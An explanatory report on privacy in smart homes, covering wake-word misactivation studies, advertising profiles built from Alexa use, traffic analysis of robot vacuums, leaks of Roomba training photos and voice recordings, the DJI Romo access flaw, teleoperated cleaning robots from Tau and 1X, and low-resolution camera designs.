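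Some of the triggers sounded like the wake word, but many did not. Indistinct speech and foreign languages seemed to cause more misactivations. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, produced the most per word. The researchers suggest that people who do not speak English clearly may be at greater risk of an accidental recording, though they did not test this directly.

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor taped over each speaker's indicator. The researchers played 24-hour samples of television, news and people reading aloud. Another sample, recorded at four-person dinner parties in private homes, was the closest either study came to ordinary conversation. The researchers played every sample twice and removed cases in which someone had said the wake word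 or a related word.

| Wake word | Misactivations in 12 days of television, news and reading | Misactivations in one day of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 1 |
| Alexa | 99 | 1 |
| Computer | 77 | 3 |
| Amazon | 57 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| OK/Hey Google | 16 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 1 |

The ranking was different for the dinner-party recordings. "Alexa" averaged about eight misactivations a day on the other material but had only one in the day of dinner parties, while Google's speaker had almost half as many that day as in the other twelve days combined. One day of recordings is too little for a reliable rate, but it suggests that results from television do not fully apply to a kitchen. Results for "Echo" also differed between the two studies. It was among the worst combinations in the first study and the least troublesome of Amazon's four wake words in the second, which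 used a newer model of speaker.

Schönherr and colleagues also rooted a first-generation Echo to observe how it detected its wake word. Its software scored each sound from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled the wake word. Above 0.57, the light came on and the Echo began to upload audio. Between 0.1 and 0.57, the software registered a near miss but sent no audio. While the Echo was playing music or in a call, the upload threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out then.

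Amazon's follow-up check in the cloud usually stopped a mistaken stream only after the Echo had uploaded at least one to two seconds of sound. For several wake words, including Amazon's, the cloud software also accepted about half of the mistaken activations, and the device could then upload ten seconds or more. Microsoft's check accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197 mistaken activations.

The rooted Echo also stored 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current adverts for Amazon products, so that an advert containing the word "Alexa" would not wake it. It occasionally sent Amazon reports of which ones it had detected. No test with a light sensor would have caught these reports. The researchers warn that Amazon could use them to work out what a household watches, but they did not find that Amazon does so.

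### What is known about generative assistants

Both studies tested software from 2019 and early 2020, before companies rebuilt their assistants around large language models. Their rates are therefore out of date, and no comparable public test of Alexa+ or Google's Gemini for Home seems to exist. Such a test matters more now because, according to Comparitech, both assistants send nearly all speech to the cloud once activated.

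Two papers show that assistants still wake by mistake. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) uses 3,667 human-labelled interactions with a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 (36%) were unintended. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) examines what people had said when a mobile assistant failed and returned a stock reply. About 71% of the labelled utterances were unintended, and many were stretches of background talk. These figures don't show how often assistants wake by mistake, because neither paper relates its count to how long the devices were listening. The second dataset also contains only utterances that received a stock reply, with duplicates removed.

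*Not All Speech Is Intent* also proposes software that checks the transcript and silently drops requests nobody meant to make. This would spare people unwanted answers, but the assistant would already have recorded and transcribed what they said. Misactivations would also be harder to notice, because a household could take the silence to mean that the device had stopped activating by mistake.

Future tests will also need a new definition of a mistake. Dubois and colleagues could identify one by searching the subtitles for a wake word. That does not work in Alexa+'s Follow Up Mode, where a tester would have to judge whether each remark was meant for the device.

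### Do conversations with a speaker feed advertising?

Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, examined adverts for signs of what Amazon does with requests after receiving them, which a router cannot show. They created ten fictional customers, each with a separate Amazon account, Echo and internet address. For each of nine customers, they installed the 50 most reviewed skills in one category, such as fashion, dating or health, and had a synthetic voice speak the sample commands. The tenth, the control, used no skills.

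A program logged in to each account and visited websites where the browser can see how much advertisers bid to show an advert. Advertisers tend to bid more for someone they know something about, so if the fashion customer attracted higher bids than the control, information from the Echo had probably influenced the bids.

Installing skills made no clear difference to bids, but after the skills were used, six of the nine customers attracted significantly higher bids than the control. The median bid for the customer with pet skills was about five times the control's. The study's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times higher, is weaker than it sounds because it compares the highest bids for the health customer with the control's average, and the overall difference between those two accounts was not statistically significant.

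All nine comparisons also use the same control account, so anything odd about that account would affect every result. This problem is less likely, though, because the control account's bids were similar to the other accounts' bids before anyone spoke to the speakers.

The adverts gave less evidence. The researchers examined 334 of the more than 20,000 adverts by hand, and only a few had an apparent link to the skills. For example, the health customer had used a skill about the benefits of essential oils and saw an advert for them.

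Iqbal and colleagues also asked Amazon for the data on each account. Amazon listed fashion and beauty among the fashion customer's interests, which is direct evidence that it inferred advertising interests from Alexa use. But it returned no interests for six customers, even though advertisers had bid significantly more for five of them. Either Amazon's answers were incomplete or the advertisers learned about these customers in some other way, so an empty reply to a data request does not show that a company has no profile.

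In the network traffic, 446 of the 450 skills contacted Amazon and only 31 contacted an outside company, so Amazon itself appears to have been the main channel. The researchers saw little tracking in the Echo's traffic compared with what earlier studies had found on smart televisions, yet the bids still changed. They also found 41 advertising companies that matched their cookies with Amazon's, which lets two companies recognise the same person on the web.

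This experiment examined which skills people use and did not test whether the recordings themselves are used for advertising. According to the researchers, Amazon did not use voice recordings for this purpose at the time, although it had patented the idea. *From Speech to Data* (2024) examines the same question for Google, whose smart speakers receive both the words of a request and the sound of the user's voice, which may contain clues to the user's identity and state.

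In *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. In 1,171 experiments, they gave test accounts different personalities, then requested the companies' data on those accounts to see which labels they had acquired. The labels were sometimes wrong or inconsistent, and could take days or weeks to change. Northeastern Global News reported that the risk varied greatly between assistants. With Alexa, the advertising labels came from shopping commands.

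This may matter more for Alexa+. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that customers complete three times as many purchases with it as with the older Alexa. If Amazon still uses shopping to assign the labels, it now has more purchases to base them on, but the experiment would have to be repeated on Alexa+ to find out whether it does.

### Reading a vacuum's encrypted traffic

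Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size, timing or destination. Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024), in *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, tested how much these details reveal about a Roomba i7 in an Oslo home. They let the robot run for a month, then recorded two weeks of traffic while nobody used it. After they removed routine network messages, only about 4,000 of 5 million packets remained, so any real activity would stand out.

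The researchers then triggered six events ten times each, including starting a scheduled clean, pressing the robot's button and removing its dust bin. For each event, they looked for packet sizes that always occurred together. When the robot started automatically, for instance because the owner's phone had left the home, the same six packet sizes appeared in all ten recordings. An eavesdropper who recognised that pattern could infer that the home might be empty, and would know that someone was in if they recognised a button press.

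The researchers tried their patterns in a second home and concluded that some events were identifiable there too. However, they tested only one model, and a software update could change the packet sizes. An eavesdropper would also need to be close enough to pick up the Wi-Fi signal or able to monitor the household's internet connection.

*Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (Burgiel, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at a German university, examines what a next-door neighbour could learn about a household from its Wi-Fi signals. Using encrypted signals alone, Burgiel could tell when media devices were in use, infer when people slept or worked, and estimate the rough layout of the flat.

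Generative assistants may leak information in a similar way. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work that inferred the topic of a language model's reply from patterns in the encrypted traffic. It is an open question whether the same method works on a smart speaker, which receives its answers as sound.

Encryption hinders auditors more than these eavesdroppers, because auditors need to see the content of what a device sends. The Oslo researchers could tell that a Roomba was cleaning but could not have distinguished a floor map from a photograph. To see content, someone usually has to find a security weakness. Ulsmåg and colleagues describe a study of Neato vacuums that used weak encryption and shared private keys. The researchers in that study could use the exposed data to work out the size of a home, its residents' daily schedule,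 how many people lived there and whether they had pets.

The programmer Harishankar Narayanan monitored his iLife A11, a vacuum that cost about $300, and found that it was constantly sending data to servers in China. According to hi-tech.ua's *Budget robot vacuum cleaners send detailed 3D maps of apartments and houses*, the data included a detailed map of his rooms, sent without his consent. This second-hand account of one machine is a reason to test other cheap vacuums, but it is weak evidence of how they behave.

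A lack of suspicious network traffic does not prove that a device protects privacy either. The device can store data and upload it after the audit ends. The company can also find new uses for data it already holds, or pass it to a partner from its own servers, and neither would show up on the home network. Traffic tests are therefore good at catching devices that send data they should not, but poor at ruling out other privacy problems.

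### Sensing without a camera

Sami and colleagues turned a robot vacuum's lidar into a microphone. Their attack is the best-known example of a sensor that reveals more than its purpose requires. They gained root access to a Xiaomi vacuum, changed its software and trained a machine-learning model to match vibration patterns with sounds.

*Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* (Corbett, 2026) presents this as a reason to think twice about buying a robot vacuum. It matters most to buyers who choose a vacuum without a camera or microphone, believing that it cannot pick up speech. How well that choice protects them depends on how well the maker secures the software. Corbett also describes the security flaw that exposed about 7,000 of DJI's Romo vacuums.

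A vacuum's ordinary cleaning records are also much easier to exploit than vibrations measured with a laser. In the Neato study, those records were enough to learn about a family's routine, without repurposing a sensor.

### Comparing policies and promises

*Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026) checked Google Home, Alexa and Siri against Canada's privacy law and tested how easily people could use their controls. Google Home scored highest for usability, but its account and device settings overlapped confusingly. Alexa made common privacy tasks easiest, but its retention rules were unclear and it was slow to carry out deletions. All three made important controls hard to find, relied mostly on people opting out, and gave little confirmation that a choice had taken effect.

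Policies can also be too vague to compare. An appendix to *Privacy across the boundary* tabulates how various assistants transmit, share, encrypt and anonymise data. It lists anonymisation as "unclear" for Amazon's speakers and encryption as "unclear" for Samsung's Galaxy Home. The small companies behind Alexa skills disclose even less. Of the 450 skills that Iqbal and colleagues tested, only 188 had a working link to a privacy policy, and 129 of those policies mentioned neither Alexa nor Amazon.

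An accurate statement about one part of a robot vacuum's system can give a false impression of the whole. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes a 2020 article about Ecovacs, which said that the neural network runs offline on the robot to protect privacy. The company could still collect photos to train the network. Ecovacs said that it anonymises data on the machine before uploading it, but a photograph without a name attached can still show a face or a letter on a table. Vacuum Wars reports that iRobot says 95% of its training images come from volunteers or from employees in controlled settings. An outsider could not check either company's claim by looking at encrypted traffic.

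Some promises have been easier to test, with mixed results:

- **The light shows when an Echo is sending audio.** Schönherr and colleagues confirmed this on the device they rooted, and traffic patterns suggested the same for almost all the other speakers. The exception was Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload near misses with its light off.
- **Every activation appears in the owner's history.** Amazon and Google say so, and Dubois and colleagues found that between 96.4% and 99.3% of misactivations appeared both on camera and in the history. Four that the camera saw were missing from the history, and in three of those cases the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio.
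- **Footage stays at home.** Eufy advertised this for its security cameras. In 2022, according to Vacuum Wars, researchers found that the cameras were uploading footage to the cloud without encryption.
- **Amazon explains how it uses Alexa data.** When Iqbal and colleagues did their research, neither Amazon's privacy notice nor its Alexa pages mentioned that using the speaker could influence adverts. Amazon added this after the researchers published their results.

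The findings on secret recording are the most reassuring. Neither team found that the major speakers were deliberately listening in, and Dubois and colleagues found no sign of hidden wake words. But they tested software that is now about seven years old, and an owner cannot assume that the light on a current speaker is as reliable as on those they tested. Amazon's correction of its policy helped by telling customers about the advertising but did not end it, and a guest who asks the Echo a question is unlikely to have read the update.

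## Cases in which strangers saw or heard inside homes

Network traffic tests can trace household data only as far as the manufacturer's server. Most public knowledge of what happens to the data after that comes from leaks, complaints and chance discoveries. In some cases, the company had sent recordings to people it paid to label them. In others, a security flaw gave a stranger access. With the first humanoid cleaners, the service customers buy includes a remote operator who can see inside the home.

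### Roomba pictures sent out for labelling

In 2020, iRobot was using pictures from the homes of employees and testers to teach its vacuums to recognise objects. The reporter Eileen Guo told Marketplace, an American radio programme, that the test robots sent the pictures to iRobot's servers and that iRobot shared them with companies that label training data, including Scale AI in San Francisco. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects and posted at least 15 of the images in social media groups where they talked about work. Screenshots reached MIT Technology Review, which published the story in December 2022.

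One picture showed a child. A series of stills showed a young woman on the toilet, with her face visible in some. Other pictures showed ordinary rooms in several countries, some with people in them and one with a dog.

iRobot confirmed that its robots had taken the pictures, but said they were development models with hardware and software that it had never put in a product on sale. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, wrote that the images came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements. According to MIT Technology Review, the company ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the photos. iRobot says it notified the people whose photos were among the 15, but it did not answer when asked whether it would notify anyone else who had taken part.

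iRobot would not release its consent agreements, but nearly a dozen people who had tested robots between 2019 and 2022 came forward after the first article, and half a dozen of them shared similar versions of a short "global test agreement". It required testers to accept that iRobot might use their video, images and audio for purposes including machine learning and object detection. iRobot did not state in the agreement that people would look at the pictures, but it did promise to vet its outside contractors and hold them to strict confidentiality. One tester, Greg, believes the company broke that promise.

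iRobot's spokesman replied that tests involving annotation had further terms of their own, and that the company could not be sure these testers had taken part in the work in question. Both points limit what the complaints prove. The further terms may have been clearer, although the magazine never saw them, and the testers who complained may not be the people in the leaked images.

The testers came away from the same form with different ideas of what they had agreed to. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, understood that someone would tag videos of his home and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly, but he objected that a contractor had been able to export the data. Greg expected people to look only at the few cases that software could not handle. Another tester had skimmed the terms and missed the part about sharing video with third parties. Several Americans did not know that their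 pictures would go abroad, because the agreement's warning about foreign servers was addressed only to participants outside the United States.

The agreement also encouraged participants to remove anything sensitive from the rooms where the robot worked, "including children". Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an anti-surveillance campaign group, objected that this leaves one person to consent for everyone in the house. Parents would also have to predict where their children would be whenever the vacuum was running, for weeks at a time. Participants received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for taking part.

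The leak broke the rules that the contractors worked under. HotHardware's *It Sucks When Your Robot Vac Records You On The Toilet* reports that the head of Hive, a rival labelling company, thinks such sharing is hard to control. This is plausible, since people who label pictures alone at home have good reason to ask one another about shapes they can't identify. A confidentiality clause lets the company hold a worker responsible after a leak, but it does not stop the worker from taking a screenshot.

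iRobot said that it had shared more than two million images with Scale AI, and it had sent others to different labelling firms. It would be a mistake to divide 15 by two million and call the result a leak rate. The 15 are the images that reached a reporter, and the magazine's interviews with labellers suggested that others had probably gone online too.

### Contractors who heard voice recordings

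Three years before the Roomba story, journalists had found that workers also listened to recordings from the main voice assistants. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employees and contractors in several countries reviewed Alexa recordings, some as many as 1,000 clips per shift. They used an internal chat room to get help with unclear words and sometimes to share clips they found funny. Two of them believed they had heard a sexual assault.

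In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor and judged that 153 had started without a clear wake word. Later that month, a contractor told the Guardian that people who checked Siri's recordings for Apple regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

The companies had told customers that they used recordings to improve their services, but had not said plainly that people would listen to them. iRobot's agreement was unclear in much the same way, since most people who read "machine learning" will assume that only a computer is involved.

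All three companies stressed how little they reviewed. Google put its share at about 0.2% of recordings. At that rate, a household that makes 20 requests a day would have about 15 of them reviewed each year if the sample were drawn evenly. The sample would also include recordings made by accident. Apple's reviewers, for instance, had to hear such recordings to judge whether someone had meant to activate Siri. Teaching software to reject misactivations requires examples of them, so reviewers are especially likely to hear people who never addressed the device.

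The reports changed the companies' practices. Apple and Google suspended human review and later resumed it only for customers who opted in. Apple also apologised and said that only its own employees would listen from then on. Amazon continued but let customers opt out, so it may still review the requests of anyone who never finds the setting.

Lawsuits took much longer. At the start of 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million, up to $20 per device, to settle claims that Siri had recorded private conversations after activating by mistake. Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims in January 2026. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Some plaintiffs had alleged that their private conversations led to targeted adverts, but the cases settled without a finding on this, so neither payment is evidence that it happened. American regulators took separate action against Amazon over Alexa and its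 Ring cameras.

### Vacuums open to the wrong person

DJI, the Chinese drone maker, unintentionally let Sammy Azdoufal see inside its customers' homes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then accepted his proof that he owned one vacuum as authority over nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

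The exposed data included live camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status information, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026). Keller, writing for the Swiss retailer Digitec, adds that Azdoufal could see when each robot returned to its charging station. None of the owners had agreed to this, and a better password would not have prevented it, because the fault was on DJI's side. Encrypting the data on its way to the server would not have helped either, since the server released it to the wrong account. A researcher who recorded one Romo's traffic, as the Oslo team did with a Roomba, would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

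Azdoufal and the technology site The Verge checked the fault and reported it. Keller writes that DJI responded within 24 hours and that access had ended by 11 February 2026. The Verge criticised DJI's first statement, in which the company claimed to have discovered the flaw in January. DJI agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000, but The Daily Perspective's *DJI Pays $30,000 for Romo Vacuum Breach; Security Gaps Remain* (2026) reported in March that other weaknesses still had no fix.

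DJI also said that nobody appeared to have misused customers' data (DroneDJ, 2026). This may well be true, but it is hard for an outsider to check. If the servers treated an intruder as the owner, their records of the intrusion may look much like those of an owner checking on the cleaning.

In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. In Minnesota, an intruder shouted racist abuse through a robot in front of its owner's family, and the owner could see in the app that someone was using the camera. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other services and said it had found no breach of its own systems. However, security researchers had shown months earlier that an intruder could get around the PIN meant to protect the camera. Ecovacs promised an update.

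The disagreement over the cause matters because the cause determines who has to act. If reused passwords were to blame, owners could protect themselves by choosing new ones, but if the PIN did not work, they could only cover the lens or wait for the manufacturer to fix it. Both explanations could be correct, since an intruder could have used a stolen password to get into the account and then got past the weak PIN to reach the camera.

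In both cases, the intruder's view depended on remote viewing through the robot's camera, a feature some owners want. Dreame, another maker, told CHOICE that its cameras do not normally store photos or video while an owner watches live. This limits what a thief could later take from the company's servers, but it does not stop someone from watching live without permission.

### How far cases can be counted

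Organisations that track AI failures have begun to log such events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors the news for them. Its entry *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) classifies the flaw as an incident because a fault in an AI system led directly to unauthorised access. The separate AI Incident Database also lists it as a single incident.

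The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how many homes were affected. The Romo flaw exposed thousands of homes, while the Minnesota intrusion affected one. Whether a fault is listed as an AI incident also depends on the product. The Romo counts as an AI system because it navigates by itself, although the fault was an ordinary failure to check permissions. The same fault in a simple baby monitor might not be listed.

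Individual cases can show that a failure is possible and how it happens. The Roomba images show that a picture can get from a bathroom to Facebook without any hacking, through a chain of companies that each had a contract with the next. The Romo case shows that one missing check can expose every robot of a model at once, so an owner's risk depends partly on how well the maker protects other owners' robots. No survey or traffic test had revealed either problem in these products.

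These cases cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen. That would require knowing how many homes have the devices and how many intrusions nobody noticed. Strangers' access became public here because contractors leaked the material, a hobbyist was honest, or an intruder wanted attention. It stays hidden when a labeller looks at a picture and tells no one, or when an intruder only watches. Journalists also have more reason to write about a picture of a woman on a toilet than about a thousand pictures of furniture, so the published cases are probably fewer than the true number and worse than the typical case. A better estimate would require an auditor to examine the companies' records of who opened which recording.

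### Remote operators as part of the service

Unlike the people in the cases above, a customer who hires a teleoperated robot knows, at least in outline, that someone is watching or listening. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, has said that "much of the work will be done by teleoperators in the beginning" (DroneXL, 2025). When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, operators controlled the robot for every task, according to Fortune.

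1X has promised that owners can use an app to set when an operator may take over, and that they can mark no-go zones. The robot can also blur people, though descriptions of this feature differ. The Robot Report says that NEO can blur the faces of people it interacts with, while Ynetnews' *NEO* says that 1X will blur anyone who does not wish to appear. Unless the robot blurs everyone by default, guests would have to know that an operator might see them before they could ask to be blurred.

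It is unclear whether 1X has delivered a NEO to any customers, so nobody can yet say how well these controls work for them. According to Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, 1X sent a remotely operated NEO to live with the filmmaker Jason Carman for two days in September 2024, and it made coffee and told a joke there. The "initial consumer deployments" that Contrary Research mentions could be either trials like this or sales.

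Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, has got further with a different business. It brings a humanoid robot to a customer's home to clean for an hour, then takes it away. The service opened to invited customers in late July 2026, when the company had eight robots and used most of them for development. Euronews (2026) reported that the service had reached more than 50 homes after about a month. By November, it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

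KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes Tau's privacy terms at length, and they are unusually frank. They differ from 1X's promises on most points that would matter to someone in the room:

| | NEO, as 1X has described it | Tau, under its own terms |
|---|---|---|
| When an operator can watch | During periods the owner sets | Throughout every visit |
| Rooms | Owner marks no-go zones | No bedrooms or bathrooms unless the customer opts in; customer can exclude other areas |
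| Faces | Robot can blur them | Tau stores them unblurred but does not run facial recognition |
| Refusing data collection | Owner can opt out of some of it | Customer cannot refuse recording |

BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports the 1X opt-out but does not make clear how much an owner can refuse.

Tau's robot has cameras on its head and both wrists that record the whole visit, and the company says "there is no separate, sanitized copy." Its microphones are off, which is a substantial protection because the operator can speak to people in the home but cannot hear them. In the kitchen-table example, a Tau operator could have watched the friend talk about his epilepsy without hearing what he said, but could still have learned of it by seeing his tablets if he had left them on the counter.

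Besides the operator, supervisors and support staff can view the footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and Tau's engineers and outside contractors also have access. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* adds that the live feed goes only to operator stations inside Tau's building, but that people can open saved video from elsewhere. A company that labels the video gets what Tau calls view-only access. This would stop it from downloading files, but the Venezuelan contractors spread the Roomba pictures as screenshots, and anyone who can view a picture can usually photograph the screen.

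Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the company has "full control" over its data because it built its own cameras, network and computers. Owning the equipment helps against some intruders, but it doesn't let Tau control what a contractor remembers or copies. A company that shares footage with contractors depends on them to keep it safe.

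The rule about rooms also depends on the operator, who is supposed to keep the robot out of areas that Tau says are off limits. Even then, a camera in the hall can see through an open bedroom door. Excluding bathrooms may not mean much in practice either, since they are among the rooms people most want someone else to clean, and Tau advertises one of its robots as a bathroom specialist.

Tau keeps footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for it to be deleted. If the company has already trained a model on the footage, it will not use the footage again, but it admits that it cannot "un-train" the model. The Gadgeteer found that Tau's terms also give it a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, even if the customer closes the account. This default conflicts with the findings of the survey by Frik and colleagues, in which very few people accepted indefinite storage of a bystander's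 data, whether they played owners or bystanders.

Anyone present can stop a Tau visit at any time, a right that smart speakers rarely give bystanders. But the customer then loses the $30 unless Tau decides to refund it, so a guest's objection to the camera can cost the host money. Tau also requires an adult to stay home throughout, so somebody who can object is always there, but that adult may not have told a flatmate about the footage. Neighbours may not know about it either. During one visit for MIT Technology Review, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, where its cameras could have filmed anyone who came past.

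### The argument that robots need footage from homes

Both companies defend the arrangement by saying robots cannot improve without it. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," Børnich told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. He called this a "social contract" that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 accepts. Tau says the only way it knows to build an autonomous cleaner is to learn "from real work in real homes".

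The technical case is fairly strong. Pebblebed, one of Tau's investors, explains in *Tau Robotics* that language models learned from the vast amount of text on the web, but no comparable collection of recordings exists for robots doing housework. Existing recordings often come from one setting or cover a small range of tasks. Video of a person cleaning would be less useful because it doesn't record a robot's movements. When a Tau operator uses a robot to wipe a table, the company stores the camera footage, the operator's commands, the positions of the robot's joints and the forces on them. The model can then learn which movement suits which view.

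1X also wants its robot to see as much variety as possible. Børnich gives the example of a coffee cup, since a robot that has practised in one kitchen may fail with a different cup on a different shelf. A company that rented ten flats and hired people to live in them would still miss most of the odd layouts and clutter in customers' homes.

The companies ask for more than the argument supports. Robots may need recordings from many homes, but that does not mean they need one from every customer. A company could pay volunteers who know exactly what they are agreeing to and let everyone else refuse. iRobot says it gets most of its training images from volunteers and employees, although its history shows that this works only if volunteers know who will see the images. Roborock says it trains its recognition software in simulated homes. Simulation would not replace all of Tau's footage, because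 folding a sock is much harder to practise in simulation than recognising one, but Pebblebed mentions that Tau uses simulation too.

The argument also doesn't show that the company has to keep faces. A cleaning robot has to detect people to avoid them, but it doesn't need to identify them, and Tau says it never tries to. Blurring might make it harder for a model to learn what a person looks like, and tests of visual filters could measure how much harder. Storing footage indefinitely needs a separate justification. Engineers may benefit from using old footage to train a better model next year, but they could do much of this with footage from customers who agreed to it.

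The makers also describe the operators as temporary. Koch expects to phase them out around 2028 or 2029. His co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl says the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, but an operator still watches every visit. Operators will therefore keep watching even as the robot becomes more capable, as long as someone has to be ready to help when it gets stuck. The cameras will remain after the operators are gone, as will the footage from the visits they watched.

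### The comparison with a human cleaner

Many households already let a stranger see almost everything they own. A cleaner notices the unpaid bill on the table, the medicine by the sink and the second toothbrush. If that is acceptable, a defender of home robots can ask why someone cleaning remotely through a robot should be worse. The Robot Report discusses a similar comparison with Airbnb and Uber, made by Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot at the start-up The Bot Company. Both services raised privacy concerns but became ordinary anyway because they were cheap, convenient and new.

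In some respects, a remote cleaner gives a household more privacy than one who comes to the home. Tau's operator cannot hear a quarrel in the next room, as an in-person cleaner could. A remote operator also cannot pocket a letter or copy a key. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* notes that Tau refuses jobs that involve medication or cash. Some people may also be less embarrassed if a stranger sees their dirty bathroom remotely rather than in person.

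The main difference between a human cleaner and Tau is that Tau may keep a recording of what it sees. A cleaner who notices a bill will probably forget the amount by the evening, but Tau's cameras may record it clearly enough to read, a risk that Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, raised with CBS News. Other people can look at that recording years later, for reasons unrelated to the cleaning. In terms of contextual integrity, the type of information is similar, but the recipients and the conditions have changed.

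The customer also knows less about the person watching. Someone who employs a cleaner knows her name and face, can see when she is looking at something, and may have found her through a friend. Those ties give the cleaner a reason to be discreet, because she could lose several clients by gossiping about one. Tau's website names its robots and describes their strengths, but refers to the person controlling them as "one trained operator". The company can discipline an operator, which provides some accountability, but the customer would have to learn of the indiscretion first and then rely on the company to act.

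A visit from Tau's robots is like one from a cleaner who wears cameras on her forehead and both wrists, films the whole visit, and gives the film to her employer to keep for as long as it likes. Some households would accept this for a lower price. Tau says recording is part of the reason for its prices, which began at $30 for an hour with one robot and have since changed to $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit. Because Tau does not sell the same visit without recording, customers cannot tell how large their discount is.

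Vogt's comparison with Uber works better as a forecast than as a justification. He may be right that people will get used to home robots, but the robots' popularity would not show that people approve of what happens to the footage, for the same reasons that buying a smart speaker does not. The situations also differ, because an Uber passenger shares a car with the driver for a few minutes and can see who is there. Tau's terms are closer to those of a driver who films every passenger and keeps the recordings to train a driverless car.

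Even an exact comparison with a cleaner would only justify treating robots like cleaners. Tau is considering offering home health care in the future, according to Newsroom America. A nurse who helps someone wash has a much stricter duty of confidentiality than a cleaner, and few patients would expect the nurse to film them.

Much of the objection to Tau's service would disappear if the company did not record. Tau does not offer, at any price, a visit in which the operator watches live without sound or recording. Such an operator would learn roughly as much about a home as a cleaner does, and in some homes less.

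## Keeping data on the device and collecting less of it

Data minimization means collecting, sending and keeping no more data than a stated purpose needs, and some laws require it. A Tau visit without recording would be an example. Engineers can fit a sensor that captures less, process its data on the device, send less of it elsewhere, delete it sooner or show it to fewer people. Capturing less is the safest option, because nobody can leak a detail that the device never captured, but it is also the hardest to undo if a robot turns out to need that detail.

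### Sensors that capture less

A robot that steers by its camera cannot move safely with a shutter over the lens. Sullivan and colleagues mention a compromise called sensor redirection, in which the robot points its sensors away from something private. About half the households in the study by Li and colleagues wanted a robot to turn its camera away in this way. The protection lasts only until the software turns the camera back, and the microphones can still pick up sound.

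Other designs leave the camera on but give the robot very little detail. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot steered with pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 pixels in total, compared with 147,456 in the full-size pictures. Software enlarged each picture and labelled the regions in it, for instance as floor or chair. The robot found its target (a sofa, chair, table or painting) in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 37 using full-size pictures. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

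The researchers also showed an AI model 130 pictures of faces, debit cards, passports and private chats at four sizes. They asked it whether each picture contained private information and, in a separate test, whether it contained readable private information.

| Picture size in pixels | No private information found | No readable private information found | Match with correct region labels |
|---|---|---|---|
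| 384 × 384 | 6% | 27% | 36% |
| 32 × 32 | 42% | 66% | 30% |
| 16 × 16 | 48% | 100% | 27% |
| 8 × 8 | 66% | 100% | 16% |

Huang and colleagues recommend 16 by 16 because it is the largest size that passed the readability test every time. But the model found private information in about half of those pictures when the information did not have to be readable, sometimes because it recognised the outline of a card. An outline does not reveal the card number, so readability is a fair test for cards and chats. It is a poor test for people, because in a home with four residents, a tall shape in a red jumper may be enough to show who came out of the bathroom. The test also used single pictures, while a moving robot takes many of the same scene, which together can contain more detail than any one.

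The robot had no low-resolution camera, so it took sharp pictures and shrank them in software. Huang and colleagues argue that an intruder could steal the sharp pictures in the moment before the software shrinks them, so they want cameras that never take sharp pictures.

In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 people, who tended to prefer capturing images at low resolution to blurring them afterwards. They also regarded depth images as more private than colour ones. In a second survey, 149 people judged pictures taken by a robot as it approached something private, such as a face or a passport. For pictures taken from more than three metres away, the most common answer was that 32 by 32 pixels was coarse enough to remove the private information. At 30 to 45 centimetres, most answers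 were 16 by 16 or 8 by 8.

A face at 30 centimetres is ten times as many pixels wide as the same face at three metres, so the same camera reveals much more up close. The researchers propose that a robot lower its camera's resolution as it gets closer. That would suit a robot crossing a room, but one that has to pick up a glass needs the most detail when it is closest.

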